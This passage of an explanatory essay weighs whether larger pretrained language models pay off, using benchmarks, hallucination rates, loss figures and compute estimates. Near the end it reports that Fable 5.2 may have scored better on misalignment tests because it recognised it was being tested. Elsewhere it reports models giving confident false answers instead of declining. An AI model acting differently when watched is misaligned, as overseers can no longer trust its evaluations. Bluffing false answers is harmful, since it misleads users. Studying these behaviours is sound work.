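| GPQA Diamond | 52% | 1.99 |

Scores on GPQA Diamond rise by two points a month for models of the same size, so a model can score 24 points higher than one from a year earlier. On Li's own questions, the gain is about 0.1 points a month, which he couldn't distinguish from zero. He calculated that it would be about 1.3 points a month if developers were learning to compress facts as quickly as they have learned to compress skills. Benjamin and Lawrence, who criticised much else in the paper, found that this result held up however they analysed the data.

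A small new model can therefore match a large old one on GPQA Diamond and still know far fewer obscure facts. This is the clearest example so far of what McLaughlin described, a real difference between two models with equal scores.

Some of the monthly gain comes from training on tasks like those in the benchmarks. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt compared 56 base models, which have been through pretraining but not post-training. Newer models beat older ones pretrained with the same amount of compute. When the researchers gave every model the same extra training on tasks like those in the benchmark, the newer models' advantage largely disappeared. Developers had apparently been including more of this kind of material in pretraining. This isn't cheating, because it doesn't require the real test questions, but it means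 that a benchmark score partly reflects how much a model has been trained for that kind of test.

The study supports the idea that targeted training can help a small model match a large one on benchmarks, but it doesn't show that the large model is better at every task neither was trained for.

### Does knowing more mean inventing less?

OpenAI suggested that GPT-4.5's broader knowledge would make it hallucinate less. On SimpleQA, more right answers almost had to mean fewer wrong ones, because GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o almost never declined to answer. GPT-4.5's right and wrong answers add up to 99.6% of the questions, and GPT-4o's add up to 100%. When GPT-4.5 didn't give the right answer, it gave a false one 99% of the time, compared with 94% for o3-mini by the same calculation. GPT-4.5 answered far more questions correctly than o3-mini, but it was no more likely to decline when it didn't have the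 right answer.

The testing company Artificial Analysis measures that second quality. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced its benchmark, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. A model's hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers it gives divided by all its responses that were not correct, including refusals and partial answers. Some very large models do badly on this measure. The blogger Oliver Shrimpton (2026), in *Bigger models are not the way*, listed rates of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for GLM-5.2, an open model with 753 billion parameters.

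Shrimpton concluded that the size of huge models keeps them from learning to say "I don't know". But aesthesia, a Hacker News commenter, pointed out that DeepSeek V4 Flash, less than half the size of GLM-5.2, had the worst hallucination rate of all. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Artificial Analysis found that accuracy was strongly correlated with size but hallucination rate was not.

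Post-training is a better explanation. In Li's data, GPT-4.1 bluffed on 98% to 99% of the hard questions it failed to answer correctly, while the mini and nano versions of GPT-5 bluffed on 3% to 4%. OpenAI made all of these models, and its smallest ones admitted ignorance most often. By October 2026, the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon.

What matters to a user is how often a model says something false, which depends on both qualities:

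share of questions answered falsely = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

Aesthesia gives Opus 4.8's accuracy as 47%. With a hallucination rate of 36%, it would answer about 19% of questions falsely. A model with GPT-5.5's rate of 86% would have to answer about 78% correctly to give as few false answers. As OpenAI suggested, knowing more reduces false answers if nothing else changes, but a developer can often reduce them further by teaching a model to decline to answer.

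### Attempts to measure the feel

Nuance and taste are much harder to test. McLaughlin, who says he coined "big model smell", helped create a creativity benchmark called AidanBench. In it, a model answers the same open-ended question repeatedly and must give a different answer each time. A second model judges whether each answer is coherent, and software measures how similar it is to the earlier ones. The test stops when the model produces nonsense or repeats itself, and the score is the number of acceptable answers before then.

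In the early results, model size did not determine the ranking. Perhaps size doesn't help much with this kind of creativity, or perhaps the test doesn't measure what users value. A dull answer that passes counts as much as a brilliant one, so a model scores well by having many ideas and keeping track of them. Someone who admires GPT-4.5's jokes probably cares more about how good the best one is than how many there are.

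In June 2026 kalomaze, a pseudonymous AI developer, tried to test for big model smell directly and ranked Claude Opus 4.6 first. The result is hard to assess because the few available details come from social media posts. A test of feel may also reward a style that its designer likes, and outsiders can't check whether Opus 4.6 is especially big.

Li's ranking is quite different. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% on his questions and Opus 4.6 scored 73.5%, or 75.1% with reasoning. The two models are nearly tied on the four easier tiers, and GPT-5.5's lead comes entirely from the hardest three. On tier 6, GPT-5.5 got 67% right, while Opus 4.6 without reasoning got 33%.

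If big model smell depended only on size, and both tests measured it well, their results should agree. They may disagree because Opus 4.6 is as large as GPT-5.5 but its refusals hide some of its knowledge. This is plausible, because one of the scoring rules Li tried in his reply to Benjamin and Lawrence gave an estimate of 1.9 trillion parameters for both GPT-5.5 and the next Claude model, Opus 4.7. But it seems more likely that kalomaze's test picks up something besides stored knowledge, such as judgement or the character Anthropic gives its models in post-training.

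Kalomaze, or anyone else with the prompts, could check whether scores rise with model size by running the test on open models of known size, as Li did with his own test. If scores rose steadily with parameter count, Opus 4.6's first place would be some evidence that it is very large. They should also test a small model trained on Claude's outputs. If that model scored nearly as well as Claude, the test would mostly be measuring manner.

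## Does it show that pretraining larger models still pays?

A larger model should know more, but a company has to pay to train it and pay again each time someone uses it. Lambert guesses that training GPT-4.5 took about ten times GPT-4's compute. OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, so condensing a 10,000-token report into 1,000 tokens cost 90 cents, compared with about 3.5 cents with GPT-4o.

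The original GPT-4 had also been expensive, at $60 per million output tokens, or $120 for a version that accepted longer inputs. But developers had since become used to steep price cuts, and few wanted to return to the old prices. In mid-April 2025, about six weeks after releasing GPT-4.5, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model, as Chow and Gross-Whitaker recount in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*.

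### The pessimistic reading

By then OpenAI had a cheaper way to improve its models, which was reasoning training. Pessimists concluded that using ten times the compute for pretraining had improved the models less and cost far more. OpenAI's launch video showed GPT-4.5 doing worse than o3-mini, which Chow and Gross-Whitaker describe as 50 times cheaper.

Better evidence for this view came in December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote about how AI companies should decide when to slow down. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) pointed out that a model's loss after pretraining doesn't account for the reinforcement learning that follows. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports the losses and capability scores of four OpenAI models. The losses are for a sample of OpenAI's own code,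 and the scores come from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's combined benchmark index.

| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score after all training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, so the 22-point gap between their scores must come almost entirely from post-training. GPT-4.5 had a much larger pretraining run but scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o.

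Broader evidence supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began improving almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models were on the rise. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Apart from GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training.

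It would be a mistake to read the table as a fair race, though.

The index is made up of benchmarks, so it can't measure qualities that benchmarks miss, and many of those benchmarks test the kinds of task that reasoning training targets. The table also lacks a model with both GPT-4.5's pretraining and o3's reasoning training. If the two gains simply added up, that model would have scored about 159, well ahead of o3.

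### What a lower loss is worth

Members of the team that trained GPT-4.5 defended it in a discussion OpenAI published in April 2025. They said that test loss had fallen as predicted and that the model had also gained common sense and a grasp of nuance.

Outsiders can now see roughly how far the loss fell. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, on the same scale as GPT-4.5's 0.876. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate such a number. For each token in the sample, take the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, then average the negative logarithms:

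loss = −average of ln(probability of the correct next token)

Reversing the formula gives a typical probability of about 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4 and a little under 42% for GPT-4.5. The second improvement was less than half the size of the first, which may partly explain why users had to search for it. The comparison is rough because, according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI may not have corrected for a change after GPT-4 in how its models divide text into tokens. The sample is also all code, which is not what people mainly praised GPT-4.5 for.

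A fall in loss that matches predictions shows that the training run worked and that pretraining had not reached its limit, but not that users gained anything worth the price. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but a much lower capability score, and o3 would have been a much better choice for a customer with a hard mathematics problem.

The capability gained from a given drop in loss also changes over time. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. According to 机器之心, METR found no comparable acceleration in capability scores. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that some of the apparent acceleration in loss is a measurement artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

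Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, still considers loss the better guide to what matters. *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues that the industry's other methods are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from pretraining. This is compatible with Kaplan's figures, since reasoning training may have drawn out abilities GPT-4o had already gained in pretraining, and a stronger pretrained model might have more to draw out.

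### Was GPT-4.5 ahead of its time?

Lambert made a similar case when GPT-4.5 came out. He called it "ahead of its time" because research on DeepSeek's R1 and related models had found that reinforcement learning works better on bigger models. In his view, OpenAI had released a good base model before doing much reinforcement learning on it. He also thought OpenAI had been using GPT-4.5 internally to help train other models. If so, its price and sales are poor measures of its value.

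OpenAI's later choices only partly support Lambert. If a base model the size of GPT-4.5 had been clearly worth the money in 2025, OpenAI would presumably have used one for its flagship, but GPT-5.2's loss was still close to GPT-4's. Lambert thought this was because AI companies had scaled models beyond what their hardware could serve at a reasonable price, and he expected newer chips with more memory to help.

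To check whether GPT-4.5 had fallen short at all, Chow and Gross-Whitaker estimated how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute. They used eight Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, all released by Meta within eight months. GPT-4.5 was on the trend or slightly above it. A commenter on their essay objected that post-training had also improved between generations and perhaps become more focused on the benchmarks, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from pretraining without access to the underlying models. Even if the trend is right, staying on it is a modest achievement when each step takes ten times as much compute as the last.

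Their economic argument is stronger. Reinforcement learning improves the particular skills it covers, so a company whose customers want many different things must pay to train each skill, and training one can damage another. Pretraining improves many skills at once. Reasoning models also write many tokens before they answer, and the customer pays for those tokens. A larger model that needs fewer tokens can be cheaper even at a higher price per token.

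At 2025 prices this rarely favoured GPT-4.5. If o3-mini cost a fiftieth as much per token and spent 10,000 tokens on a problem, GPT-4.5 had to solve it in fewer than 200 tokens to be cheaper. But input prices had fallen twelvefold between the original GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A similar cut for GPT-4.5, with o3-mini's price unchanged, would have raised the limit to 2,400 tokens, enough for a fairly long answer. So although the argument was a weak defence of GPT-4.5, it gave quite a good reason to expect larger models to return.

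### Spud and Mythos

Lambert expected that in "as soon as a year" most of the models people worked with would be as large as GPT-4.5, and fast. He was roughly right about when OpenAI would return to pretraining, since Cotra and Denain date the acceleration in its loss to February 2026. GPT-5.5, or Spud, followed in April. Li estimates that it has 4.7 trillion parameters, which is close to Lambert's guess of five to seven trillion for GPT-4.5, though either figure could be far off. But there is no good evidence that most models in use had reached that scale.

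Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's chart as showing that GPT-5.5 and GPT-4.5 had similar losses. Brockman promoted GPT-5.5 as a new pretraining run with big model smell, but by this measure it predicted code about as well as GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier and soon retired. The obvious difference is that GPT-5.5 also benefited from another year's work on post-training. This fits Lambert's account well, but it means that GPT-5.5's success can't be credited to pretraining alone.

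Claude Mythos Preview, from the same month, looked like better evidence that size helps. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it cost about five times more, which suggests a model about five times larger. Todd also listed an unusually big increase in training compute among the possible reasons for its jump in capability. Opus 4.7, a cheaper Claude model from about the same time, stayed close to Anthropic's earlier trend. If the company's algorithms had suddenly improved, one might expect both models to have jumped. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that Mythos took about 10^27 operations to train, about 40 times Chow and Gross-Whitaker's estimate of 2.5 × 10^25 for GPT-4.

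There are other explanations. Todd warned against reading much into a single data point and thought Anthropic might have been catching up. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observed in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic just started large-scale reasoning training later. Anthropic's acceleration began some months before Mythos appeared, so a larger model can't fully explain it.

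Kaplan's article is a more serious challenge to the argument from size. 机器之心 reports that he wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reports Anthropic's clarification that this total includes post-training. Chow and Gross-Whitaker estimate that GPT-4.5 used about 2.5 × 10^26 operations for pretraining alone. At least some of the best models of 2026 therefore needed less than half the training compute of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI retired in 2025.

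Anthropic has an interest in seeming efficient. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish said outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train Claude, and that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. But his compute figures are more credible because he used them to argue for a lower regulatory threshold, which would cover more of Anthropic's own models.

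Neither statement refutes Greenblatt's guess about Mythos. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" could be true even if Mythos and Fable had used more than 10^26 operations, and he suspected that they had. Without a figure for Mythos itself, it remains possible that Anthropic's largest model gained a great deal from extra compute while its other models improved mainly through better algorithms.

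### Parameters, compute and data

Much of the dispute comes from treating "big" as a single quantity. Chow and Gross-Whitaker used a standard approximation for pretraining compute:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

This is why Lambert could multiply five times the parameters by twice the data to get ten times the compute. Total parameters don't appear in the formula, so a mixture-of-experts model can be enormous without needing an especially large amount of compute to train.

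Nesov guessed that the Opus 4 models have about 450 billion active parameters and were trained on 60 tokens per active parameter, or 27 trillion tokens. That comes to about 7.3 × 10^25 operations, which is below Kaplan's figure. Nesov also assumed that total parameters are eight times active parameters, which gives 3.6 trillion. Kaplan's statement about compute therefore doesn't imply that Claude models are small. Since recall of rare facts seems to improve with total parameters, such a model could recall many of them and still have taken less compute to train than GPT-4.5.

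The formula also counts every training token equally, although some text is much more useful than other text. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix as one thing developers can still improve. Adding code would probably lower the loss on OpenAI's all-code sample without making the model larger. Raschka wished OpenAI had plotted loss against training compute, because a chart of loss against time doesn't show whether bigger runs, better data or better algorithms lowered the loss.

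Anthropic's figures, again as 机器之心 reports them, show how quickly such improvements can overtake size. Its losses are not comparable with OpenAI's.

| Model (2026) | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

Opus 5.5 is smaller than Fable 5.2. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 and Fable 5.2 share a pretraining run, which would make them about the same size. If so, Opus 5.5, from September, overtook the larger Fable 5, from June, on both measures. Fable 5.2 then put the larger line ahead again by two points. On these numbers, extra size gives a real lead, but the company's own cheaper models soon erase it.

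Larger models may also be less prone to misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what their developers intended. Anthropic post-trained Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 in the same batch, then ran automated tests for such behaviour. The scores, where lower is better, improved with each step up in size, from 3.19 for Haiku to 3.10 for Sonnet, 2.79 for Opus and 2.67 for Fable. This is closer to a controlled comparison than anything available for GPT-4.5. Kaplan called the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most likely to recognise that it was being tested and may have behaved better for that reason.

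No one can cleanly divide the credit for AI progress between algorithms and scale, either. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of that progress to algorithms. But Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many algorithmic improvements help more as training runs grow. In his invented example, a mixture-of-experts design increases efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and by a factor of 4 in a run 100,000 times larger, so a company that had never scaled up would have seen little reason to adopt it.

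AI development also remains expensive, even with cheaper training runs. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it. Anthropic also still seems to be pursuing larger models. Nesov expects the pretraining run that it has postponed to January 2027 to produce a model bigger than Fable, using about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. Most of its 2026 models used fewer than 10^26.
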